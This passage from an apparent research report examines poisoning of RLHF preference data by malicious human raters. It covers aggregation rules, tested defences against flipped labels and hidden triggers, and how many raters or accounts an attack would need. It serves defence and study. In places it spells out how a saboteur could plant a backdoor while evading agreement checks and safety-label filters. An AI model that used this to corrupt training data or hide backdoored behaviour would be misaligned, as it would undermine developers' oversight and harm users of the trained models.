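3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable median that the ranges allow, like the cautious policy in the previous section.

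The median limits how much a rater can gain by exaggerating. If four raters give a feature weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 and a fifth claims a weight of 100, the mean is about 20 but the median is still 0.2. With $n$ comparisons per rater and $d$ features, a rater's gain from lying is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, multiplied by a factor that is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the features poorly. The loss in average reward is at most of order

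$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

with a similar coverage factor on the second term. The first part comes from using a median where the goal is a mean, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. That presumably requires preferences to be spread symmetrically, since the median and mean of a skewed population differ however many raters there are.

The second part is the main drawback. With 100 raters and 100 features, each rater must supply a million comparisons, ignoring constants, to bring it down to 1. If the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep this part the same size. The proof also assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features and that a policy can set the average of each feature independently of the others, but real features such as length and detail tend to move together.

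Strategyproofness removes a reason to lie, but a saboteur can do harm without lying. A rater who sincerely wants the chatbot to praise the supplement can say so truthfully, and the method treats this as one more preference to satisfy. The bound on average reward also assumes that every rater either tells the truth or follows a best strategy for their own preferences. For this reason, Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from research on adversarial corruption.

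The median still gives some protection against saboteurs. For a rough calculation, suppose the developer knows each rater's weights exactly and a share $m$ of raters claims an enormous weight on one feature. The median for that feature then moves to the point below which a fraction $0.5/(1-m)$ of honest raters fall. With 10% malicious raters, it moves from the 50th to the 56th percentile of honest raters, and with 40%, to the 83rd. At 50%, the saboteurs can set it wherever they like.

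Letting raters vote on each prompt separately is also strategyproof, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves. A vote records which response a rater prefers but not how strongly, so raters have nothing to exaggerate. The paper also shows that ordinary anonymous RLHF resembles a lottery. If the features are fixed and the model meets the same mix of prompts in training and in use, its average effect on each rater's welfare is the same as if a randomly drawn rater chose the answer to each prompt. Malicious raters who supply 5% of the labels on every prompt then have the same average effect as if they decided one prompt in twenty.

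### Honest minorities look like attackers

Every method in this section gives less weight to raters who disagree with the rest, and some of those raters are sincere. If 10% of honest raters hold an unusual view and everyone else holds the opposite one, the majority-vote formula shows that a vote of three raters cuts the share of labels reflecting the minority view from 10% to 2.8%. A filter for outlying raters may remove the raters who hold it altogether.

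Trusted comparisons do not solve this, because somebody has to decide what counts as a trusted answer. The theorem by Steinhardt and colleagues defines a reliable worker as one whose ratings broadly agree with the manager's. That is reasonable when raters judge whether a supplement interacts with a medicine, but harder to defend when they judge whether a joke is offensive, because a group with different sensibilities would count as unreliable. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices developers face, including whether to drop annotators who give too many unexpected answers and whether to average out disagreement or preserve it. It finds that developers make these choices in very different ways and often give only partial reasons for them, or none.

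Removing raters can change the result substantially even when nobody is malicious. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) filtered out the annotators whose judgements of harmful content were least consistent. This raised the average harm rating and flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have used them to screen out these annotators in advance. The paper leaves open whether such filtering improves the reward model.

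Filtering out inconsistent raters could help an attacker, since a rater who always promotes the same product is consistent. If 5 of 100 raters are malicious and the developer drops 20 honest but inconsistent ones, the malicious share rises from 5% to 6.25%.

Developers can also protect minorities directly, though this makes training somewhat less robust to malicious raters. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a floor, such as a rule that no rater may end up worse off than under a model that chooses between answers at random. The floor gives extra weight to raters who would otherwise fall below it. In a test on 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers, ordinary RLHF left some people worse off than random choice would have. Floors limited this harm but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a small number of raters whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. A malicious rater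 who reported preferences opposed to the majority's would receive the same extra weight.

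## Which defences have been tested, and against which attacks?

Voting between raters changes how a developer collects comparisons. A developer who already has a dataset, perhaps from many unknown contributors, can still filter it, change the training method, or inspect and repair the trained model. Researchers have tested each of these approaches, but usually against only one or two kinds of attack.

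### Filtering a finished dataset

Most filters look for records that stand out statistically. The spectral method, developed for image classifiers in 2018, runs every training example through the trained model and takes the last layer's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the example. It then finds the direction in which these embeddings vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. Poisoned images tend to be among them because the classifier has learned that the trigger predicts a particular wrong label, so its last layers amplify the trigger's signal.

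Pathmanathan and colleagues tried the spectral method on language models trained with DPO on comparisons that contained a trigger. Even when 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, enough to install the backdoor firmly, the method did not separate them from the clean ones. Without any separation, a filter removes both kinds in proportion. If it dropped 10% of the 42,537 comparisons, about 1,910 of the 2,130 poisoned ones would remain, and the poisoning rate would still be 5%. The method may have failed because each poisoned comparison favours a different harmful answer, whereas poisoned images all point to the same wrong label.

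Another method from image classification drops examples whose gradients lie far from the others early in training. Pathmanathan and colleagues also discuss this method and conclude overall that their attacks can evade existing anomaly detection.

This failure concerns filters that use a model's internal numbers. Word counts could still expose a rare trigger such as "SUDO", and paraphrasing could remove it, but neither could handle a trigger that is an ordinary word or a topic. Trim-K, the trimming defence described earlier, also removes records before training, but it removes those whose flips would have the largest effect, whether or not they look suspicious.

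### Correcting many ratings with a few clean ones

A developer can also keep the doubtful records and correct for their errors. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) does this with a small set of clean ratings. It uses ratings of single answers, such as likes, instead of comparisons, because product users give such ratings more readily.

Each answer has two error rates in this method. The chance that a good answer gets a bad rating is $\mu$, and the chance that a bad answer gets a good rating is $\nu$. If a good rating counts as $r=1$ and a bad one as $r=0$, the corrected rating is

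$$\hat r = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

Suppose that raters mark 20% of good answers as bad ($\mu$) and 10% of bad answers as good ($\nu$). The correction then changes a good rating to 1.29 and a bad one to −0.14. A truly good answer receives an average of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a truly bad answer receives an average of 0. The errors cancel on average, though not for each answer. Pan and colleagues apply a similar correction to the training loss and prove that the corrected loss is unbiased if the error rates are right.

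The developer doesn't know these rates, so a small network estimates them for each answer. The method corrects the ratings with the current estimates and matches the answers to others with similar content and clean ratings. It adjusts the estimates until the corrected ratings agree with the clean ratings as closely as possible. The matching uses optimal transport, which pairs two sets of points with the least total mismatch.

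Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three public datasets, keeping 5% of the training data clean and corrupting the rest at random, with some answers more likely than others to get a wrong rating. The reward model in the main test was built on Llama 3. The table shows R², which is 1 if the model predicts the clean test ratings perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting their average.

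| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

CleanRM improved greatly on ordinary training but only slightly on the best earlier method. It also did not have the lowest average absolute error. On HelpSteer its error was 0.163, compared with 0.076 for the best method. R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.34 to 0.10 when CleanRM estimated one rate for all answers instead of a separate rate for each.

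The method needed few clean ratings. With 20% noise and a fifth of the clean set (1% of the training data), R² stayed above 0.47 on UltraFeedback and above 0.80 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The method also worked on larger models than those used in any of the preference attacks described earlier. With Llama 3.1 70B, it raised R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.67 to 0.81.

The improvement carried over to language models trained on these rewards. Pan and colleagues used GRPO to train two 8-billion-parameter models and had an AI judge rate the models' answers to harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of such requests disguised to get past a model's refusals, the safety score rose from 0.67 to 0.79 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.52 to 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B.

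None of these errors came from an attacker. The correction requires $\mu+\nu$ to be less than 1, which random mistakes normally satisfy but a malicious rater may not. In the herbal supplement example, only the paid rater rates replies about the supplement. If they call every flattering reply good, then $\mu$ is 0 and $\nu$ is 1 for those replies, and the formula divides by zero because the ratings contain no information about which replies are good.

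A clean sample could still help a developer notice the problem. In the 0.5% attack, 212 of Anthropic's 42,537 harmlessness comparisons contain the trigger. Experts who re-rated a random 5% of the dataset would see about 11 of them, and might notice the odd word or the reversed labels. But nobody has tested whether CleanRM could correct the rest from so few examples, and Pan and colleagues leave comparisons to future work.

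### Limiting the model's confidence

DPO's loss keeps falling as the model grows more confident in a recorded choice, even a false one. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), also published in October, penalises high confidence. The full method also prepares the model for changes in its mix of users and in the wording of prompts, but Jian and Yang switched off those parts for their poisoning test.

Let $m$ be the chosen answer's lead in the DPO score. Jian and Yang suppose that an adversary could flip each label with a probability of up to $\rho$, and they minimise the worst possible loss, which is

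$$-\log\sigma(m)+\rho\max(m,0).$$

For one comparison, this loss is lowest at a lead of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is 2.2 points if $\rho$ is 10%. The loss for plain DPO keeps falling as the lead grows.

The penalty applies only when the model agrees with the recorded label. When the model disagrees with a flipped label, the lead is negative and the label pulls as hard as in plain DPO. In the earlier example with a two-point lead, the flipped label's pull is still 0.88, whereas R3M's offsets would cap it.

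A calculation for one pair with many labels shows what the penalty does instead. If a share $p$ of the labels favours one answer, the fitted lead satisfies

$$\sigma(m)=p(1-\rho)$$

as long as the right-hand side is above one half for one of the answers. Otherwise the two answers tie. Suppose that $\rho$ is 10% and that flips have given the worse answer 55% of the labels. Plain DPO would give it a lead of 0.20, while TPO gives a tie. TPO therefore blocks a narrow false win but can't restore the better answer. It also weakens true preferences. An honest 80–20 split produces a lead of 0.94 instead of 1.39, the same reduction that a malicious share of 10% would cause.

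Jian and Yang tested poisoning on LLaMA-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. The model completed short social media posts, and the labels favoured completions that expressed fear and, to a lesser extent, anger. Jian and Yang flipped 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% or 40% of the training labels, either at random or on the pairs with the largest gap in reward, and measured accuracy on clean test comparisons. They compared TPO with plain DPO, with rDPO, which corrects for random flips at an assumed rate, and with Dr.DPO, which guards against noisy pairs more generally.

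All the methods lost accuracy as the rate rose. Their order depended on the attack:

- With random flips, rDPO did best. TPO generally beat plain DPO and was about as good as Dr.DPO.
- With flips on the largest gaps, Dr.DPO did well at low rates, and TPO was the best method at higher rates.

As with NR-DPO in the Trim-K experiments, the method designed for random flips did best against random flips but not against chosen ones.

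The lowest rate in this test was 10%, twice the rate that Rando and Tramèr considered impractical for an attacker, so the results provide little evidence about whether TPO is worthwhile at 1% or 2%. At 5%, Trim-K with a penalty did more harm than the attack, and TPO could cause the same problem through the harm it does to true preferences. There is some evidence against this. In Jian and Yang's main experiment, which had no flipped labels, full TPO agreed with 90.6% of test preferences and plain DPO with 88.8%.

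The developer also has to choose $\rho$. Jian and Yang tried 5%, 10% and 20% and selected the best on clean validation data, so a developer would need a set of trusted comparisons to do the same. The test had no trigger, so it doesn't show whether TPO weakens a backdoor. The calculation above suggests it would weaken one only slightly, because all the labels on prompts with the trigger agree. With $p=1$ and $\rho=10\%$, the malicious preference could still reach a lead of 2.2 points.

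### Detecting a trigger inside a reward model

A developer who uses RLHF can examine the reward model before using it to train a language model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) looks for signs of a trigger in the reward model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for an input. Because each number usually contributes to many concepts, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input.

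They tested Rando and Tramèr's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained with 10% of its comparisons poisoned. They took comparisons that the model ranked correctly, added the trigger to the prompts, and kept the cases in which this reversed the ranking. They then trained a small classifier on 70% of the comparisons to tell triggered from ordinary ones by how much each feature differed between the two answers, and tested it on the rest.

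On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the classifier was 92.7% accurate with the sparse features and 54.3% accurate with the raw activations. Guessing would be about 50% accurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods, the classifier was 99.3% accurate with the sparse features and 88.7% accurate with the raw activations.

With 92.7% accuracy, the classifier would still raise many false alarms in a real dataset. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 comparisons contain the trigger and that the classifier is equally accurate on poisoned and clean comparisons. It would flag about 460 poisoned comparisons and about 7,300 clean ones, so only 6% of the flagged comparisons would be poisoned. A developer could use it to choose comparisons for human review, but not to delete them automatically.

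The researchers also tried to repair the reward model without retraining it. They compared activations with and without the trigger, identified the features that the trigger raised most, and suppressed them whenever the model scored an answer. On Anthropic's data, this restored the correct ranking in 95.1% of the cases that the trigger had reversed and kept it in 95.6% of ordinary cases. Suppressing the raw activations in the same way restored only 0.8%. A second repair, which learned a correction to the score from all the features, restored 91.5% on TruthfulQA but only 21.3% on Anthropic's data.

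Both the detector and the repairs learned from examples containing the trigger. A developer who has such examples already knows the trigger, and could delete the affected comparisons and retrain. The paper reports that its detector keeps its advantage on variants of the manipulations that were not in its training data, but this is easier than finding a backdoor in a model that may not have one. The test also covered only a reward model with a 10% poisoning rate. At 0.5%, the trigger reverses the model's preferences only partly, so its features might be harder to detect.

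### Searching for an unknown trigger

In 2024, Rando, Tramèr and other researchers ran a competition at the IEEE SaTML conference to see whether people could find hidden triggers in language models. They released five 7-billion-parameter models, each with a different secret trigger planted through poisoned safety training. Entrants had to find a string for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible. The organisers gave them the models' parameters, a reward model to measure harmfulness and a set of prompts.

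The best entries found strings that made the models considerably more harmful, but none worked better than the planted triggers. Because the five models were similar, the leading teams could compare how each one represented every word in its vocabulary. The words that differed most between models were good candidates for the triggers, which greatly reduced the number of strings the teams had to try.

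A developer who suspects one model would not usually have four others that differ mainly in their triggers. The closest substitute might be to split the raters into two groups and train a model on each group's comparisons. If all the malicious raters were in one group, only one model would contain the backdoor. Splitting the raters would double the cost of training and halve the data for each model, and it wouldn't work if both groups included malicious raters who used the same trigger.

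### Does further clean training remove a planted preference?

Additional training is attractive as a defence because the developer doesn't need to know what the attacker planted. In studies by Souly and colleagues and by Sanderson and colleagues, later training weakened or deactivated backdoors but didn't always eliminate them.

In both studies, the backdoor came from example answers that the model learned to imitate. Neither study tested whether clean comparisons can remove a preference that poisoned comparisons planted. The simplified reward model from the section on dataset size suggests that the kind of clean data would matter. In that model, a separate weight $u$ favours the harmful answer when the trigger is present. Suppose poisoning has raised $u$ to 4, so that the harmful answer leads by two points on prompts with the trigger.

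Only honest comparisons that contain the trigger would lower $u$. With a step size of 0.01, about 290 of them would make the two answers equally preferred, and about 840 more would return $u$ to zero. A developer would therefore need to know the trigger to remove the preference efficiently. In a real network, ordinary clean training might also erode the preference, but how much it would do so with comparison data is an open question.

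### Defences and attacks side by side

The table includes the earlier results for R3M and Trim-K. An empty cell means that none of these studies tested that defence against that attack. No defence has results for all three attacks.

| Defence | Random flips | Chosen flips | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral filtering | | | Failed at a 5% poisoning rate on models with 7 billion parameters |
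| CleanRM | Helped with random errors in ratings of single answers, on models of up to 70 billion parameters | | |
| TPO | Generally better than DPO at 10–40%, 1 billion parameters | Best of four methods at the higher rates, 1 billion parameters | |
| rDPO | Best of four methods at 10–40%, 1 billion parameters | Behind TPO at the higher rates | |
| Dr.DPO | About as good as TPO at 10–40%, 1 billion parameters | Strong at low rates, behind TPO at higher ones | |
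| R3M | Better than DPO on Llama 2 7B | Slightly better than ordinary training at 12.5% in a simulated robot; both collapsed at 25% | |
| Trim-K with penalty | Worse than DPO at 30%, linear model | Better than DPO at 20–30%, worse at 5%, linear model | |
| Suppressing sparse features | | | Restored 95% of reversed rankings in a reward model with 7 billion parameters and a 10% poisoning rate; required examples with the trigger |
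| Searching for the trigger | | | Partly successful on models with 7 billion parameters; entrants had five models to compare |
| Further clean training | | | Weakened or deactivated backdoors planted through example answers |

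## What share of a real feedback dataset could malicious raters control?

The tested defences leave gaps, so a developer's safety depends partly on how many comparisons an attacker can supply. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons corrupted the reward model, and poisoning about 5% planted a backdoor in the model trained with PPO. Such an attack could take one rater or several hundred, depending on how many raters the developer employs and how they share the work.

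### How many raters, and how much work each?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to help train InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. The reward model's training data contained 33,207 prompts, and a contractor ranked between four and nine answers to each. Ranking four answers produces 6 comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so the dataset held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. A contractor with an equal share of the work would have ranked answers to about 830 prompts. Reversing a single ranking of nine answers would flip 36 labels, and for most comparisons nobody else's label would contradict them, because OpenAI usually collected only one.

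Rando and Tramèr poisoned comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected about 162,000 comparisons from workers on Upwork and on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Roughly 20 of the workers produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. Later, 28 regular workers and 115 occasional ones answered a demographic survey. If the pool was about that size throughout, the other 120 or so workers supplied less than 0.2% each on average.

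Meta's dataset for Llama 2 was much larger, with 1,418,091 comparisons, according to the company's report, *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators supplied them in weekly batches, and Meta did not disclose how many annotators it used.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Who wrote the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 | 200,000 to 1.2 million | Customers (80%), contractors (20%) |
| Anthropic, 2022 | About 20 supplied 80% | About 162,000 | The rater |
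| Llama 2, 2023 | Not disclosed | About 1.4 million | The rater |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | Over 90,000 | About 240,000 | The rater |

Chatbot Arena lets anyone vote, though it uses the votes to rank models rather than train them. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. An ordinary user has almost no influence, but someone who cast 1,200 votes would supply 0.5% of the data.

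### What one rater controls

Rando and Tramèr's attack requires the same person to write the prompt and label the answers, and Anthropic and Meta both collected data this way. Anthropic's workers made about four comparisons per conversation, so one worker would have needed about 53 conversations to produce the 212 comparisons that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model.

InstructGPT's data would have been harder to attack. Customers wrote most of the reward model's prompts and all of the PPO prompts, so a contractor's trigger would not have appeared in PPO. To get it there, the contractor would also have needed a customer account, and OpenAI kept at most 200 prompts per user ID.

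Some raters could also write answers, as Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacker could. Bai and colleagues let their Upwork workers edit one of the model's responses and recorded the edited version as better than the original. These edits made up less than 10% of the data from the last phase of the project. Meta made editing a regular step for its next generation of models, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Annotators improved the response they preferred, and the edited version ranked above both originals.

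Meta's procedure for Llama 2 also let raters say how much they preferred an answer, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". The loss for the reward model then became

$$L = -\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m),$$

where the margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. If two answers have equal scores, an ordinary label pulls with a strength of 0.5, but a label with a margin of 1 pulls with a strength of 0.73. A malicious rater could claim a strong preference every time.

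Meta excluded safety comparisons in which the chosen answer was unsafe and the rejected one safe, which would remove the most obvious flipped preferences. But this filter relies on safety labels that Meta collected at the same stage as the preferences. If the same annotator supplied the labels and the preference, a malicious one could evade the filter by labeling both answers unsafe. Such pairs made up 35% of the safety data, so the labels would not look unusual.

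### How often honest raters agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If honest raters independently pick the better answer with probability $a$, two of them agree with probability

$$a^2+(1-a)^2,$$

and an agreement rate of 72.6% implies that $a$ is about 84%. Earlier calculations used this figure for honest raters. The same agreement rate would result if everyone agreed on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. In that case a few malicious labels could tip more than half of the pairs, though each would be a pair on which honest raters had no preference.

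Other projects report similar or lower agreement rates. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. *HREF* (2024), which collected four human ratings for each pair, reports an average of 67% over 11 kinds of task. *TaP* (2025) examined 300 comparisons and reports a rate of nearly 80%.

Because honest raters disagree so often, a malicious one is hard to spot. Someone who always marked the worse answer would agree with InstructGPT's other contractors only 27% of the time and would soon stand out. But one of 40 raters with equal workloads could poison 0.5% of the dataset by flipping a fifth of their own labels, and their agreement rate would fall only to about 64%. On 100 comparisons that a second rater had also labelled, chance typically shifts an honest rater's agreement rate by 4 or 5 points, so a gap of 9 points would be suspicious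 but not conclusive. If the rater flipped only one label in 20, the gap would shrink to about 2 points, and the developer would need around 1,600 such comparisons to detect it with the same confidence.

### How many people would it take?

If 40 raters label equal amounts of data, each supplies 2.5% of it, so one malicious rater could exceed a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Two who corrupted everything they labelled would reach 5%. With 10,000 raters, each supplies 0.01%, so it would take 50 such raters to reach 0.5% and 500 to reach 5%.

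Some experiments suggest that the number of poisoned comparisons matters more than their share. If so, a large pool of raters offers less protection. With 10,000 raters contributing equally to a dataset of a million comparisons, each would supply 100. Three of them could supply 212 comparisons, enough to corrupt a reward model, and 22 could supply the roughly 2,130 needed for a PPO backdoor.

Uneven workloads help an attacker who is willing to work hard. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 raters do 80% of the work, so each of them supplies 0.08% of the data. Seven of them could supply 0.5% of the data, and 63 could supply 5%. If malicious raters are scattered at random through the pool, unevenness makes no difference on average, and 50 of them still supply about 0.5%. But raters can often choose to do more work. The news site Bianet interviewed a contractor on a project for a leading AI laboratory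 where new tasks disappeared within seconds, so the work went to whoever claimed it fastest. After the project tripled its workforce, her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks.

Controlling several accounts has a similar effect. The table assumes that attackers corrupt everything they label.

| Pool and attackers | Share per person | People for 0.5% | People for 5% |
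|---|---|---|---|
| 40 equal raters | 2.5% | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic's 20 most prolific workers | 4% on average | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 equal raters | 0.01% | 50 | 500 |
| 10,000 raters, attackers among the busiest 1,000 | 0.08% | 7 | 63 |
| 10,000 equal accounts, ten per attacker | 0.1% | 5 | 50 |
| 10,000 accounts, ten of the busiest per attacker | 0.8% | 1 | 7 |

Attackers who wanted to hide would mix false labels with honest ones. If they corrupted only a tenth of their labels, it would take about ten times as many attackers in the larger pool to corrupt the same share of the dataset. With 40 raters who each labelled the same amount, it would take two attackers to corrupt 0.5% of the dataset and 20 to corrupt 5%.

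Extra accounts give an attacker access to more tasks, but somebody still has to do them. If a comparison takes three minutes, poisoning 5% of a million comparisons takes 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work however many accounts share it. Poisoning 0.5% takes 250 hours, and supplying 212 comparisons takes about 11. A paid rater would earn wages for this time and could use a chatbot to write the prompts.

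A small team is less likely to include a malicious rater at all. If one person in a thousand would sabotage the work, a team of 40 has about a 4% chance of including such a person, while a pool of 10,000 would include about ten. Those ten would together supply only about 0.1% of the data, and they might all want different things, whereas a single malicious rater on the team of 40 would control 2.5%. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so that they could communicate closely with full-time contractors, which probably also makes it easier to notice when someone behaves oddly.

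### What developers disclose about screening

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors with a test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to sensitive prompts and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flagging and ranking. By one measure, the test did not make contractors more consistent with each other. An untested group from the same suppliers agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons, compared with 72.6% for the tested group.

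Bai and colleagues at Anthropic selected workers by spot-checking how well they wrote, rather than by the quality of their labels, on the theory that people who held interesting conversations would also judge answers well. They banned a few workers who supplied very poor data. They also tried having workers review each other's choices but found agreement a poor guide to quality, partly because workers who discussed harder topics tended to get lower scores. They write that the usual method, sending every rater the same comparisons with known answers, did not suit them because their workers held open-ended conversations with models that kept changing.

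Less is public about Meta's raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports that Meta chose annotators for Llama 2 using tests of writing, reading comprehension, sensitive topics and answer grading. The survey could not establish whether the people who supplied comparisons took these tests, and it found no information on the number of annotators, either for Llama 2 or in follow-up work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes quality analysis and feedback to annotators only in general terms. Smaller projects sometimes give more detail. Annotators for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, first had to complete qualification tasks and then rate and rank 100 samples with known answers.

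These tests measure competence, so a competent saboteur could pass them by answering honestly and then start flipping labels. Questions with known answers, hidden throughout the ordinary work, would be harder to evade, as long as they covered the subject of the attack.

Selecting raters for high agreement could also favour people who hand their work to a chatbot. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of comparisons, while people agreed on just under 80%. Some models also matched the human raters better than the human raters matched each other. A contractor who copied a chatbot's choices might therefore look unusually reliable. If many contractors used the same chatbot, their ratings would in effect come from a single AI judge.

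### Reported failures

Contractors do use chatbots for this work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published in September on the technology news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. According to one document, some projects have more than 10,000 contractors, which is why the calculations above use that figure. Two of the three contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said this happened constantly. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told Cox that it forbids the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches.

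The company's reviewers look for repetitive words, typical chatbot punctuation and unusually fast work. These signs may expose a contractor who pastes in a chatbot's text, but would not expose a malicious rater who writes their own comments at a normal speed and chooses the wrong answer on one subject.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies that the article does not name. This person sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes picked the worst one to sabotage training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too, but said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse." International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* also quotes this remark.

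By the definition used here, this contractor is a malicious rater, though one without a narrow target. The doubt about the effect seems justified, because if 300 raters labeled equal amounts of data, one who flipped half of their labels would poison less than 0.2% of it. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison about 25% to make a model more harmful on all prompts.

Spam can involve many more people. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 Inc. magazine investigation of Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024, based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. According to the investigation, contributors to a programme that was supposed to employ experts submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT, and many were still paid. One former manager recalled 800 spammers joining their team at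 once. Some people the company caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Scale AI disputed the story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

If Scale AI is right, these workers had no effect on Google's models. Even if some of their work got through, they wanted money and had no reason to agree on a wrong answer, so their errors would mostly have added noise. Their number, 800, matters more than their aims, because a pool that admits hundreds of people without checking their qualifications would probably also admit 50 malicious raters, enough to poison 0.5% of a dataset to which 10,000 raters contribute equally.

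An attacker might not need 50 people, because rater accounts are bought and sold. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters joined messaging groups whose members offered accounts on Outlier, a Scale AI platform, and discussed similar ones. Most buyers wanted an account from a richer country, where the same work earns more. One dealer claimed to prepare ten accounts a day. He started to open one for a Spanish resident a reporter had invented, using a service that made his connection appear to come from a Spanish home. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID. Other people offered to work on someone else's account for a share of the pay, and one described working on a Canadian's account for half of what it earned.

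The dealers' claims deserve some caution, since one dealer took about $100 from the reporters and never handed over an account. Outlier says it verifies every contributor's identity and watches for suspicious behaviour, and its checks do catch people. A man who managed a team of workers complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts. In a pool of 10,000 accounts that each supplied the same amount of data, those 40 would have supplied 0.4% of it. The trade in accounts would also weaken defences that rely on knowing who gave each rating, such as limits per rater and majority votes.

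Attackers could also exploit poor security at the companies that manage raters. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 Scale AI documents that anyone with the link could open, including confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Anyone could edit some of the files. An attacker who changed a project's instructions might mislead honest raters without supplying any labels. Bianet reports that a 2026 security breach at Mercor exposed recorded job interviews and facial data, which might help an impostor pass identity checks.

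### Has anyone attacked a reward model this way?

None of these investigations found raters who coordinated their labels to corrupt a reward model, and no such attack on a commercial system seems to be publicly known. The spammers and account dealers wanted wages. The closest case is Cox's fourth contractor, who acted alone and had no particular target.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A narrow attack barely changes ordinary test results, so a developer might never notice one, and a developer who did notice would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The workers in these reports were also the easiest to catch, because they worked too fast, wrote like a chatbot or managed dozens of accounts. A rater who spent 11 hours on 212 careful comparisons would have shown none of these signs.
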